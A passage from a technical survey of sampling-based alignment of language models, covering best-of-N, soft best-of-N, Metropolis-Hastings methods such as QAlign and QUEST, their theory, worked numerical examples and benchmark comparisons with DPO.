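and otherwise keeps y. After the last response, it returns the current one. This is independence Metropolis-Hastings, a Markov chain Monte Carlo method whose proposals don't depend on the current response. It always accepts an improvement and sometimes accepts a worse response. If the current response is C and the next is B, for example, it switches with probability 0.37 at β = 1.

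If the current response follows π*, so does the next one. The probability of being at y and moving to y′ is then π₀(y) × π₀(y′)/Z times the smaller of exp(r(y)/β) and exp(r(y′)/β). Swapping y and y′ leaves this product unchanged, so being at y and moving to y′ is as likely as being at y′ and moving to y, which keeps the distribution at π*.

Kurennoy and colleagues prove that the chain's output has the same distribution as the output of a rule that draws a uniform random number U between 0 and 1 for each response and returns the response with the largest exp(r/β)/U. Taking the logarithm gives r/β − ln U, where −ln U is exponential noise with mean 1, so this rule is equivalent to ExpBoN. ExpBoN therefore has the same output distribution as independence Metropolis-Hastings, even though it takes a single maximum instead of making a series of decisions.

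The table gives the exact output distributions for the four-response model at β = 1.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Total variation from target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.416 |
| Soft best-of-N, M = 2 | 0.351 | 0.337 | 0.224 | 0.088 | 0.304 |
| Metropolis-Hastings or ExpBoN, M = 2 | 0.317 | 0.353 | 0.239 | 0.091 | 0.286 |
| Soft best-of-N, M = 10 | 0.185 | 0.281 | 0.324 | 0.210 | 0.083 |
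| Metropolis-Hastings or ExpBoN, M = 10 | 0.157 | 0.255 | 0.340 | 0.248 | 0.045 |
| Target | 0.146 | 0.238 | 0.323 | 0.293 | 0 |

### Why Metropolis-Hastings is never farther from the target

Kurennoy and colleagues prove that Metropolis-Hastings is at least as close to the target π* as soft best-of-N for every pool size. The result holds for every f-divergence, meaning any measure of the form Σ π*(y) × f(output(y)/π*(y)) where f is convex and f(1) = 0. These include KL divergence in either direction, total variation and χ². The paper is mainly about combining several models tuned for different goals, but the proof also covers reward-tilted targets.

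Both rules depend only on the weights exp(r/β), so responses with equal weights keep the right proportions among themselves. The rules can differ only in how often they pick each weight. The proof applies both to the same pool with the same random numbers and shows that, whenever they choose different responses, Metropolis-Hastings chooses the one with the larger weight. This is an improvement because even Metropolis-Hastings overrepresents low-weight responses relative to the target. In the table, both rules return D too rarely, and soft best-of-N returns it even less often.

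Under the theorem, another rule can still beat Metropolis-Hastings on a particular problem. For example, suppose two equally likely responses have weights 1/2 and 1, and the pool holds two draws. The target gives the better response a probability of 0.667. Metropolis-Hastings gives it 0.625, while picking in proportion to the squared weights gives it a closer 0.65. However, Kurennoy and colleagues prove that any rule that uses only the weights and beats Metropolis-Hastings on one problem must do worse on another, whether the error is measured by total variation, KL or χ².

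The pool size must also be independent of the draws. In the same example, suppose the program stops at once if the first response is the worse one and otherwise makes one update. The better response then has a probability of only 0.375, lower than in the reference model. ExpBoN can stop early without this problem because it stops only when a response passes the exact acceptance test.

Kurennoy and colleagues tested small artificial models whose possible responses they could list completely. They found that a second draw removed 70% to 95% of the average KL divergence from the target. In three of five settings, Metropolis-Hastings with 9 draws came closer to the target than resampling with 51.

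The advantage of Metropolis-Hastings was much harder to see on a practical task. The test combined two versions of Google's small Gemma 4 model, one tuned for accuracy and one for brevity, on school mathematics problems with up to 17 draws. The accuracies of Metropolis-Hastings and soft best-of-N differed by at most 0.14 percentage points, which could easily be chance. With 17 draws, a majority vote over the same pools was 1.2 to 1.6 points more accurate than Metropolis-Hastings, though it returned longer answers. Users may never notice the difference between Metropolis-Hastings and soft best-of-N, but Metropolis-Hastings takes no more computation, so there is little reason not to use it when the aim is to sample from π*.

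### The critical budget

No selection rule can return a response that isn't in the pool. Kurennoy and colleagues turn this into a theorem about how large M has to be. Consider the logarithm of the importance weight for responses drawn from the target. Its average is K, the KL divergence from the target to the proposal, and it has some standard deviation s. Now suppose that

ln M = K + b × s

As M and s both grow, the smallest total variation error any rule can achieve approaches the share of the target whose log weight is more than b standard deviations above K. If the log weights are normally distributed, this share is 98% at b = −2, 50% at b = 0 and 2% at b = 2. Using the exact probabilities under both distributions doesn't lower this minimum, because the proposal hardly ever produces responses with weights far above M. Soft best-of-N and Metropolis-Hastings both achieve the minimum in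 the limit.

Their example is a response made of many independent two-token blocks. In each block, the proposal gives one of two options probability 5/8, and the target gives it 1/2. K is only 0.032 per block, but it grows in proportion to the number of blocks, while s grows only with the square root of that number. For 1,000 blocks, or 2,000 tokens, K is 32 and s is 8.1. The limiting formula gives an error of about 0.98 with 10⁷ draws and about 0.5 with 10¹⁴. Reaching 0.02 would take about 10²¹ draws.

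The exponent here is about K, compared with K/ε in Block and Polyanskiy's guarantee, because the log weights cluster around their average. The guarantee also covers the worst distribution of weights possible for a given K.

A reward model gives the whole response one score, and the importance weight can't exceed exp((r_max − r_min)/β), however long the response is. If the scores stay within a fixed range and β doesn't change, longer responses needn't require more draws. The number of draws grows exponentially with length when the target applies a small preference repeatedly along the response, for example because the reward adds up over many steps.

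It is also hard to tell from the draws whether the pool was large enough. Eikema and colleagues estimate their sampler's error by averaging over its draws, but this misses any important response that was never drawn. Kurennoy and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable when the program has only its draws and their weights. Suppose the average weight is 1% of the largest possible one, and the program uses 50 draws to put an upper limit on the error of Metropolis-Hastings with M = 17. For this limit to be valid at least 95% of the time on every problem, it must be 0.33 or more at least 45% of the time, even on problems where the true error is zero, because the program can't rule out a rare response with a very high weight that all 50 draws missed. The draws can still provide a lower bound on how much closer the selection rule has come to the target than the raw proposal.

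These limits apply to choosing among finished responses. In the 1,000-block example, a sampler that corrects the probabilities at each token can draw exactly from the target, with a number of model evaluations proportional to the length. This requires calculating how much weight the continuations after each possible next token will carry, which is easy in the example but usually intractable for a real language model.

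## Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N is the simplest way to choose among finished responses. It draws N responses from the reference model π₀ and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. It doesn't require β, an upper limit on the scores or access to the model's probabilities. If people's preferences change, developers only have to replace the reward model (*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, 2025), whereas with fine-tuning they would have to train the language model again.

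People often loosely call this procedure rejection sampling because it throws away N − 1 responses. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) also uses the term this way. Unlike in von Neumann's method, however, whether a response is kept depends on the other responses in the pool.

### The output distribution

Let F(y) be the probability that one draw from π₀ scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Assume that no two different responses have the same score. The top score among N draws is no higher than y's score only if all N draws score no higher than y, which has probability F(y)^N. The top score is strictly lower than y's with probability F⁻(y)^N. The difference is the probability that the program returns y:

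π_N(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

In the four-response model, F is 0.50, 0.80, 0.95 and 1 for A, B, C and D. Their fourth powers are 0.0625, 0.4096, 0.8145 and 1, so best-of-4 returns A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.063, 0.347, 0.405 and 0.185. The probability of D is this low because 81% of pools of four don't contain it.

The formula uses only the ranking of the responses. If D's reward were 30 instead of 3, best-of-4 would return D just as often, but the tilted distribution at β = 1 would return D almost every time. Best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely as under the reference model, because it can select only from its N draws.

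### The win rate

The win rate is the probability that the best-of-N response scores higher than a fresh draw from the reference model. The N candidates and the fresh draw are N + 1 draws from the same model, so if there are no ties, each is equally likely to have the highest score. The fresh draw therefore wins with probability 1/(N + 1), and the win rate is N/(N + 1), which is 80% for N = 4 and 94% for N = 16.

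If the best-of-N response and its opponent can be the same, some contests end in a tie. Beirami and colleagues count a tie as half a win and prove that the win rate is then at most N/(N + 1). In the four-response model, the win rate of best-of-4 is 77.6%.

These figures assume that the higher-scoring response always wins. A judge who followed the Bradley-Terry model would prefer best-of-4's response to the reference model's only 68% of the time, choosing at random when the two responses are identical.

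### The KL divergence

Suppose that scores vary continuously, and replace each response by its quantile u = F(y), a number between 0 and 1. Draws from the reference model have uniformly distributed quantiles. The largest of N such quantiles is below u with probability u^N, so its density is N × u^(N−1). This is also the ratio of π_N to π₀, and the KL divergence is the average of its logarithm:

KL(π_N ‖ π₀) = ∫₀¹ N u^(N−1) × ln( N u^(N−1) ) du = ln N − (N − 1)/N

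The second term comes from multiplying N − 1 by the average of ln u under best-of-N, which is −1/N. The formula gives 0.636 for N = 4 and only 5.9 for N = 1,000.

Several papers treated this formula as exact until Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound when responses are discrete. A discrete response covers an interval of quantiles. Response B, for example, covers the interval from 0.5 to 0.8, over which the ratio 4u³ rises from 0.5 to 2.05. But every draw of B has the same ratio, 0.347/0.3 ≈ 1.16, which is the average over the interval. Replacing a varying ratio with its average lowers the divergence because x ln x is convex. The true divergence of best-of-4 in the four-response model is 0.566.

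The gap between the formula and the true divergence can grow without limit. If the model has only two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, but the formula's value keeps rising with N. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is accurate as long as N times the returned response's probability under the reference model is well below 1. Long answers usually meet this condition, but short factual ones may not. When a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model was asked "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already noticeably too high at around N = 20.

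Beirami and colleagues also propose an estimate based on the returned response's probability under the reference model. In the four-response model, this estimate averages 0.614 for best-of-4, which is closer to the true value but still too high. Papers that used the old formula overstated how far best-of-N was from the reference model, so any resulting bias in their comparisons with fine-tuning was against best-of-N.

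### Best-of-N as a tilted distribution

When there are no ties and each response is improbable, the ratio of π_N to π₀ is N × F(y)^(N−1), which equals N × exp((N − 1) × ln F(y)). Best-of-N is therefore a tilted distribution too, with ln F(y) as the reward and β = 1/(N − 1). In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) similarly describe it as essentially what RLHF would produce if the reward were transformed without changing the ranking.

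The transformation changes the gaps between responses. The top response has ln F = 0 and the median response has ln F = −0.69, so the upper half of the distribution spans only 0.69, while the lower half has no lower bound. Best-of-N is therefore good at avoiding poor responses but distinguishes less sharply among good ones. In the four-response model, best-of-4 returns A 6% of the time, compared with 15% for the tilted distribution at β = 1, but it also returns D less often (19% compared with 29%).

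Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that best-of-N equals the tilted distribution for the original reward only if the probability of a score of at most r is exp((r − b)/s), where b is the maximum score and s is a positive constant. The matching β is then s/(N − 1). There is no reason to expect a reward model's scores to follow this distribution exactly, so the match is normally approximate.

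### How close best-of-N comes to the optimum

The tilted distribution has the highest average reward of any distribution with the same KL divergence, so best-of-N can't beat it at equal divergence. Best-of-4 has an average reward of 1.71 at a divergence of 0.566. The tilted distribution at β = 1 has a higher reward, 1.76, at a lower divergence, 0.531. Lowering β to 0.97 raises its divergence to match best-of-4's and its reward to 1.80, so best-of-4 falls 0.08 short of the optimum.

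Best-of-N comes even closer to the optimum if the aim is a high win rate. Gui and colleagues show that tilting by the quantile F(y) itself, with probabilities proportional to π₀(y) × exp(c × F(y)) for some constant c, gives the highest possible win rate for a given divergence. With continuous scores, this distribution wins 80.4% of the time at the same divergence as best-of-4, which wins 80%. For N = 2, the figures are 67.6% and 66.7%.

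Gui and colleagues prefer the win rate because comparisons in their setting show which response is better but not by how much. Under the Bradley-Terry model, however, the gaps between scores are meaningful, so anyone who trusts them has a reason to prefer the original tilt. The choice of measure also affects how other methods rank. Sriraman and Block (2026) prove in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that several earlier approaches are suboptimal for win rate.

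For average reward, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that best-of-N approaches the optimum as responses get longer. They assume that a response consists of m tokens drawn independently from the same distribution, and that its reward is the sum of the tokens' rewards. They allow a divergence of δ per token and set N = exp(mδ). The argument has three steps:

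1. The divergence of best-of-N from the reference model is at most ln N, or mδ, so it stays within the allowance.
2. As m grows, the proportions of the different tokens in the winning response approach those of the tilted distribution, and so does the average reward per token.
3. Any distribution that stays within the allowance and falls short of the tilted distribution's average reward by ε has a KL divergence from it of at most ε/β.

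Together these steps imply that KL(π_N ‖ π*)/m goes to zero. The third step doesn't depend on the assumptions about tokens, and the four-response model illustrates it. Dividing best-of-4's shortfall of 0.084 by 0.97 gives 0.087, which is best-of-4's divergence from the tilted distribution with the same allowance.

The result concerns the divergence divided by the length, so it doesn't show that the two distributions become the same. If scores are normally distributed, for example, the total divergence grows roughly as half the logarithm of m. The required N also grows exponentially with length. At an allowance of 0.05 per token, a 200-token response needs e¹⁰, or about 22,000, draws. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the theorem to tokens that depend on a fixed number of earlier ones, which is closer to a real language model. The reward must still be a sum of local terms, which may not be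 true of a reward model that gives one score to the whole response.

Numerical tests suggest that best-of-N is often close to the tilted distribution. For randomly generated distributions and rewards with more than 1,000 possible responses, Yang and colleagues found a divergence of at most 0.01 between the two for every N up to 1,000. With fewer than ten responses, it stayed below 0.5. However, a near-optimal trade-off between win rate and divergence from the original model doesn't guarantee similar outputs. Beirami and colleagues give an example with three responses in which the two methods have almost the same win rate at each level of divergence from the original model but noticeably different distributions. In the four-response model, best-of-4 and the tilted distribution with the same divergence from the original model have a total variation distance of 0.19.

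### A matching β for each N

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, estimate which β corresponds to a given N when scores have a more realistic distribution. They assume that the reference model's scores for a prompt follow a mixture of two normal distributions, and that the highest scores come from the one with the larger variance. This distribution has standard deviation σ and makes up a share w of the mixture, so the expected number of draws from it is n = w × N.

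Tilting moves the mean of a normal distribution up by σ²/β and leaves its variance unchanged. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives the approximate location of the highest of n draws. Setting the two locations equal gives

β_N = σ / ( √(2 ln n) − (ln ln n + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln n)) )

With a single normal distribution and σ = 1, β_N is 0.62 for N = 16, 0.37 for N = 256 and 0.29 for N = 4,096. Increasing the number of draws 256-fold, from 16 to 4,096, therefore only roughly halves β_N.

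This calculation matches the peaks of the two reward distributions but not their widths. Faria and Smith acknowledge that as N grows, best-of-N's rewards cluster more tightly while the tilted distribution's rewards keep the same spread. As evidence for the mixture, they show the scores of 1,024 responses to each of nine school mathematics problems, and they report the same two-peaked pattern for all three reward models they used. But β_N at large N depends on the extreme upper tail, and 1,024 draws are too few to show much about it. Under Balasundaram and Rameshwar's distribution, the matching β falls in proportion to 1/(N − 1), far faster than under a normal distribution, so the formula is best used as a rough guide.

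### Fixed and moving targets

Faria and Smith use this correspondence to explain how best-of-N differs from samplers that target π*. In soft best-of-N and Metropolis-Hastings, the developer sets the target by choosing β, and more draws bring the output closer to it. Best-of-N has no separate β. It samples exactly from π_N for every N, so a larger N changes the distribution itself, favouring high scores more strongly. As N grows without bound, the probability of returning a top-scoring response approaches 1.

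The table shows the difference in the four-response model. The last two columns give the total variation distance from the tilted distribution at β = 1.

| Draws | Best-of-N: average reward | Best-of-N: KL from reference | Best-of-N: distance from target | Metropolis-Hastings: distance from target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.416 | 0.416 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 0.14 | 0.256 | 0.286 |
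| 4 | 1.71 | 0.57 | 0.191 | 0.144 |
| 16 | 2.53 | 1.70 | 0.356 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 2.99 | 2.95 | 0.701 | below 0.001 |

With two draws, best-of-N is closer to the target than Metropolis-Hastings. It gets closest at N = 6, where the distance is 0.158. As N increases further, it moves away from the target and its average reward approaches the maximum of 3.

In best-of-N, N sets both the amount of computation and how strongly the method favours high scores. This is convenient when the scores are reliable, but with a flawed reward model a large N can make the responses worse. A sampler with a fixed β can use a thousand draws without favouring high scores more strongly than β specifies, though its output will still be poor if β was a bad choice.

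A program can also keep drawing until a response reaches a fixed score, a method that Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. This is rejection sampling in the strict sense, and its fixed target is the reference model's distribution restricted to responses that reach the score. If a share w of the reference model's responses reach it, the method needs 1/w draws on average and has a win rate of 1 − w/2 and a KL divergence of ln(1/w). With an average of four draws, it wins 87.5% of the time at a divergence of 1.39, compared with 80% at 0.636 for best-of-4 when scores are continuous. If the threshold were lowered to match best-of-4's divergence, it would win only about 74% of the time.

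## Markov chain Monte Carlo over whole responses

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) can reuse a response that is good apart from its ending, whereas rejection sampling and best-of-N generate every candidate from scratch. An MCMC program keeps one current response and repeatedly proposes a change to it, which it accepts or rejects. The acceptance rule makes the resulting series of responses, called the chain, converge to a chosen target distribution. Independence Metropolis-Hastings is the special case in which every proposal is a fresh draw.

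### The Metropolis-Hastings rule

The rule dates from a 1953 physics paper by Metropolis and colleagues, and Hastings generalised it in 1970. From the current response y, the program draws a proposal y′ from some distribution q(y′ | y). It moves to y′ with probability

min(1, [π*(y′) × q(y | y′)] / [π*(y) × q(y′ | y)])

and otherwise stays at y, which then counts as the next response as well. The π* terms favour responses that are more probable under the target. The q terms correct for a proposal distribution that suggests some responses more often than others.

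The rule uses only the ratio of two target probabilities. Both contain the unknown constant Z, so it cancels, as in any comparison of two responses:

π*(y′) / π*(y) = π₀(y′)/π₀(y) × exp((r(y′) − r(y))/β)

In the four-response model, suppose the program proposes the row above or below the current one with probability 1/2 each, and stays where it is if there is no such row. The q terms are then equal and cancel. At β = 1, the program accepts a move from C to D with probability (0.05 × 20.09)/(0.15 × 7.39), or 0.906, and always accepts a move from D to C. Under the target distribution, the chain is at C with probability 0.323, so the probability that it is at C and then moves to D is 0.323 × 0.5 × 0.906 = 0.146. The probability that it is at D and then moves to C is 0.293 × 0.5, also 0.146. These two probabilities are equal for every pair of responses, a property called detailed balance, so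 once the chain's distribution reaches the target, it stays there.

To converge to the target from any starting point, the chain must also be able to get from any response to any other and must not cycle through them in a fixed order. These conditions guarantee eventual convergence but don't limit how long it takes. Karan and Du, in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), say the main downside of MCMC in practice is that convergence can take exponentially long.

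### From editing words to rewriting endings

How long the chain takes depends heavily on the proposals. *CGMH* (2018) used Metropolis-Hastings to build sentences around given keywords, to paraphrase and to correct errors. Its proposals replaced, inserted or deleted one word. Other early work redrew one position at a time using masked language models, which predict a hidden word from the words on both sides.

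A chain that makes only small edits can get stuck. Changing "Paris is the capital of France" to "Rome is the capital of Italy" one word at a time requires passing through a false sentence. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (2026) proves a general version of this for chains that redraw single tokens. If every one-token change leading out of some set of texts lowers the model's score by at least Δ, then at temperature τ a step leaves the set with probability at most V × exp(−Δ/τ), where V is the vocabulary size. With 30,000 tokens and Δ/τ = 20, this is about 0.00006, so the chain stays in the set for at least 16,000 steps on average.

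Several samplers from 2022 and 2023 are adapted from methods for continuous quantities. They use gradients to choose the direction of each change, so they need access to the model's internals.

For machine translation, Faria, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) took a simpler approach in *QUEST*, cutting the current translation at a random position and having the language model write a new ending. When they generated 25,000 proposals for one example, single-token changes almost always lowered the estimated quality, whereas about half of the new endings raised it. Transition path sampling already used a similar move, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to study outputs that a model rarely produces.

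QUEST ran chains of 128 steps on translation between English and German and between English and Russian, with two 7-billion-parameter models. It used a learned quality metric as the reward and a different metric to evaluate the results. In six of the eight combinations of model and direction, QUEST offered a better trade-off between quality and diversity than ordinary sampling. From German to English, however, ordinary sampling scored higher on the evaluation metric, even though QUEST scored higher on the reward metric.

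The main version of QUEST used a target proportional to exp(r/β), without the reference model's probability. This is a strange target because Faria and colleagues clamped the reward, so each of the infinitely many nonsense strings keeps a small positive weight. The chain stays among sensible translations only because the language model generates every proposal. In a preliminary comparison, Faria and colleagues also tried the tilted distribution, which doesn't have this problem, and found similar quality with slightly less diversity.

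### QAlign

Faria and Smith combined QUEST's proposals with the tilted distribution and a reward model trained on preferences. Their method, QAlign, starts with a draw from the reference model and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a position i at random from the tokens of the current response y, each with probability 1/|y|, where |y| is the number of tokens.
2. Keep the tokens before position i and let the reference model write the rest, which gives a proposal y′.
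3. Score y′ with the reward model.
4. Move to y′ with probability min(1, exp((r(y′) − r(y))/β) × |y|/|y′|). Otherwise stay at y.

The reference model's probabilities don't appear in step 4. To see why, let s be the part that both responses share, e the old ending and e′ the new one. The probability of a response is the probability of s times the probability of its ending given s. The probability of s cancels in the target ratio, leaving

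π*(y′) / π*(y) = exp((r(y′) − r(y))/β) × π₀(e′ | s) / π₀(e | s)

The program proposes the move from y to y′ by picking the cut, with probability 1/|y|, and drawing e′, with probability π₀(e′ | s). The reverse move has to pick the same cut in y′, with probability 1/|y′|, and draw e. The correction for the proposals is therefore

q(y | y′) / q(y′ | y) = |y|/|y′| × π₀(e | s) / π₀(e′ | s)

Multiplying these two expressions cancels the probabilities of the endings and leaves the rule in step 4. The proposal already samples endings from the reference model, so the acceptance step only has to account for the reward and the choice of cut.

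Suppose the current response has a reward of 2 and 100 tokens, and the proposal has a reward of 1 and 200 tokens. At β = 1, the program accepts the proposal with probability exp(−1) × 100/200, or 0.18. The fall in reward alone would give 0.37. The length ratio halves this because the reverse move has to pick the same cut from 200 positions instead of 100. Without the ratio, the chain would favour long responses, visiting each one in proportion to its target probability multiplied by its length.

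QAlign therefore needs only a reward model and a language model that can continue a partial response. Faria and Smith point out that it could run on a closed model through an API, though they tested it only on models with public weights. The cancellation also requires the proposals to come from the reference model, with the same sampling settings. If another model writes the endings, the program needs both models' probabilities.

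Rewriting endings can be much more efficient than drawing whole responses. Suppose a response has two halves, each independently good in 1% of draws, and the reward is the number of good halves. On average, one independent draw in 10,000 has two good halves. A chain that redraws either the whole response or just the second half, with equal probability, and rejects only proposals that lower the reward, reaches such a response in about 590 steps on average, because it can keep a good first half while redrawing the second.

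A step rewrites half of the response on average, so a chain generates about half as many tokens as the same number of independent draws. However, the steps have to run one after another. In the QUEST experiments, a run over 2,000 source texts took six hours on one GPU, while ordinary sampling took one hour.

### Choosing one answer from the chain

The last response in a long chain is approximately a draw from the target. QAlign doesn't return it, but uses the whole chain to choose an answer. If the task has a definite answer, such as a number or a letter, the program returns the most common one. For open-ended text it uses minimum Bayes risk, which selects the response with the highest average similarity to all the responses in the chain:

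ŷ = the y that maximises (1/(T + 1)) × Σ u(y, yₜ)

Here T is the number of steps, the sum runs over the responses y₀ to y_T, and u measures similarity. Faria and Smith used ROUGE-1, which counts shared words. If u is 1 when two final answers match and 0 otherwise, the rule becomes a majority vote.

The vote is a separate source of improvement. If 60% of the target's probability is on the correct answer, a single draw is right 60% of the time, but a vote over a long chain is almost always right. If a common mistake has more probability than the correct answer, voting lowers accuracy. Either way, the final output no longer follows π*.

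When a proposal is rejected, the current response has to be counted again in the vote. In the four-response model with fresh draws as proposals and β = 1, D makes up 29% of a long chain but only 10% of the accepted proposals. Faria and Smith's formula correctly includes every step, although they describe the algorithm as returning only the accepted samples.

Weighted majority voting uses independent draws and weights each draw's vote in proportion to exp(r/β). With the same β, it converges to the same answer as QAlign as the number of samples grows. QAlign may get there sooner when good responses are rare, because it can build on a good response once it finds one.

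### Why early tokens change slowly

A step rewrites the token at position j only if the cut falls at or before j, which has probability j/|y|. In a 200-token response, every step rewrites the last token, but only one step in 200 rewrites the first. Over 1,024 steps, only about 50 proposals rewrite any of the first ten tokens. Each of these is almost a fresh draw, and the chain will usually reject it in favor of a response it may have been improving for hundreds of steps.

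Faria and colleagues observed this in translation. As they lowered β, the accepted changes moved towards the ends of sentences. Many accepted proposals were also repeats, since a model often has only one likely way to finish a sentence. A high acceptance rate therefore doesn't show that the chain is exploring well. Faria and Smith set β so that QAlign accepted about half of its proposals, reasoning that this ensures good mixing. But a chain could accept half of its proposals without ever changing its opening sentence. Choosing β this way also makes the target depend on the sampler's acceptance rate, when it is supposed to express how much the reward should count.

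In reasoning tasks, the early tokens can matter most. A proof by induction and a proof by contradiction diverge near the beginning, and a chain that starts with one rarely switches to the other. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026), a follow-up to Karan and Du's paper with the same main title, analyses this in a simplified model where a text contains a few real choices and all other tokens follow from them. If the first choice comes at position b in a text of T tokens, a chain with uniform cuts needs at least on the order of T/b steps. If the chain cuts only at the choices, the steps needed grow roughly in proportion to the number of choices. For a 2,000-token proof with five choices, the first at token 10, that is 200 steps with uniform cuts and 5 with cuts only at the choices, ignoring constant factors. The theorem assumes that all the branches are about equally good.

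To find the choices in real text, Zhou and colleagues look for positions where the model's uncertainty about the next token suddenly rises. To test this, they cut solutions to competition mathematics problems at several points and rewrote the rest 16 times from each cut. Where uncertainty rose most, the number of distinct final answers was 63% of the number of rewrites, compared with 47% where it rose least. The difference is moderate, so the signal only partly identifies the important decisions.

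Their target is a power distribution, but the same cuts would work for a reward-tilted one. The acceptance rule would then have to include the probability of choosing the cut in the new response divided by the probability of choosing it in the old one. For uniform cuts, this is the length ratio |y|/|y′|. But measuring uncertainty requires next-token probabilities, so QAlign would no longer work with sampling access alone.

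### Tests on school mathematics

Faria and Smith first tested QAlign on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the reference model. They trained a reward model for the task on 64 pairs of the reference model's solutions per problem, using the known answers to select the pairs. QAlign, best-of-N, majority voting and weighted majority voting each used up to 4,096 solutions per problem, and β was 1.

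QAlign's error rate kept falling as the chain got longer. Majority voting improved quickly and then levelled off. Best-of-N had a lower error rate than QAlign at first, but its error rate began to rise beyond a certain number of draws. Weighted voting also did well early on and then fell behind.

GSM-Symbolic, the second test, changes the numbers in GSM8K problems and adds irrelevant clauses. Best-of-N and weighted voting did much worse here, probably because the reward model had learned patterns specific to GSM8K. QAlign's accuracy was nearly double that of a single draw (98% higher), but it only matched majority voting, which doesn't use the reward model. This suggests that QAlign can tolerate a poor reward model, but it doesn't show that the reward helped on these problems.

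### A comparison with DPO

The second experiment compared sampling with fine-tuning more directly. The reference model was the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning but before preference training. The fine-tuned model was the same model after DPO on 271,000 preference pairs, and the samplers' reward model was trained on the same data. Every method used 1,024 samples per question, and β was 0.5.

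| Method | Average | GSM8K | MATH500 | MMLU-Redux | TruthfulQA | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QAlign | 67.1 | 87.8 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 51.5 | 75.4 |
| DPO model with majority vote | 65.6 | 87.9 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 45.4 | 76.2 |
| Majority vote | 62.3 | 86.3 | 49.4 | 59.4 | 43.7 | 72.6 |
| Weighted majority vote | 59.2 | 85.2 | 53.0 | 62.2 | 46.1 | 49.5 |
| Best-of-N | 53.5 | 74.3 | 31.6 | 57.1 | 45.3 | 59.3 |

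MATH500 contains competition math problems, TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions, MMLU-Redux tests general knowledge, and IFEval tests whether a model follows detailed instructions. On IFEval, the "votes" are responses chosen by minimum Bayes risk.

QAlign performed best on all five benchmarks among the methods that left the weights unchanged. Its average was 4.8 points higher than that of plain majority voting. Both methods aggregate 1,024 responses from the same model, so sampling from the tilted distribution seems to have helped beyond the effect of voting.

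QAlign's advantage over the DPO model is much less secure. QAlign leads on only two of the five benchmarks, and most of the difference in the averages comes from a 6.1-point lead on TruthfulQA. Without that benchmark, the averages are 70.9 and 70.7. The 2.2-point lead on MATH500 is 11 problems out of 500. QAlign seems to have roughly equalled DPO, which is still notable because it did so without training the language model on preferences.

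The table also gives some evidence about convergence. Weighted voting scored 49.5 on IFEval, and QAlign scored 75.4. If both used the same β, they were approximating the same ideal answer, so at least one of them must still have been far from its limit after 1,024 samples. QAlign's higher score doesn't prove that its chain was close to the target, because a chain that hasn't converged could also give good answers.

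Four of the benchmarks use questions with definite correct answers, and IFEval mostly uses instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. People who ask a chatbot for advice or a short story care about qualities that none of these tests measure. For such requests, a vote over final answers is impossible, and the response that shares the most words with the others may not be the one people would prefer. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about alignment with open-ended preferences, the original purpose of RLHF and DPO.

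### Reward-guided chains in 2026

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, did test open-ended tasks. Their method, Energy-Based Decoding, applies nearly the same chain to models that have only been pretrained. It draws four responses, starts from the one with the highest reward and makes twelve proposals. The program measures rewards in standard deviations of the four initial scores, which makes β about 0.29. Four scores give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the target distribution varies from run to run.

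Wang and colleagues leave out the length ratio. They divide the current response into twelve blocks and cut at a randomly chosen boundary, so the chance of choosing a particular boundary doesn't depend on the length. Their proof that the chain preserves its target assumes that the choice of cut is independent of the response, but the boundaries move when the length changes. A 240-token response has a boundary every 20 tokens. If a cut at token 20 leads to a 600-token response, the new boundaries fall every 50 tokens, and the program can't cut at token 20 to reverse the move. The method would therefore only approximate Metropolis-Hastings even if it ran for many more steps.

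The gains on open-ended tasks were large for some models. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges responses to varied instructions, Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 8.8 to 44.5. On MT-Bench, which tests multi-turn conversation, it rose from 6.1 to 7.7 out of 10. Llama 3 8B improved much less on AlpacaEval, from 1.5 to 3.9, which suggests that the method depends on how often the reference model produces a decent answer.

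Energy-Based Decoding is compared mainly with a single direct draw and with power sampling, an MCMC method that uses no reward. Neither comparison shows how much the chain itself contributed. Energy-Based Decoding generates sixteen candidates, counting the twelve rewritten ones, and some of its gain must come from having a reward model choose among them. Best-of-16 with the same reward model would be the natural test, especially because a pretrained model often fails by rambling or ignoring the question, and even a simple reranker can filter out many such responses.

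Other recent methods use MCMC to revise only part of a response. Jiang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models at Test Time*, generate an answer about an image in reasoning steps and use MCMC to resample only the two most recent steps. Proposals then take less compute and are more likely to be accepted, but earlier steps become fixed. The target distribution favours text to which the model assigns high probability, penalises tokens that become less likely when the image is included in the input, and uses no learned preference reward.

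In *Sampling for Quality*, Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026) extend many partial responses at once and copy the promising ones. They use Metropolis-Hastings only on duplicates with low rewards. For these, they rewrite the last few blocks of text and accept or reject the change based on an estimate of how well the response could continue.

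## Token-by-token guidance and particle methods

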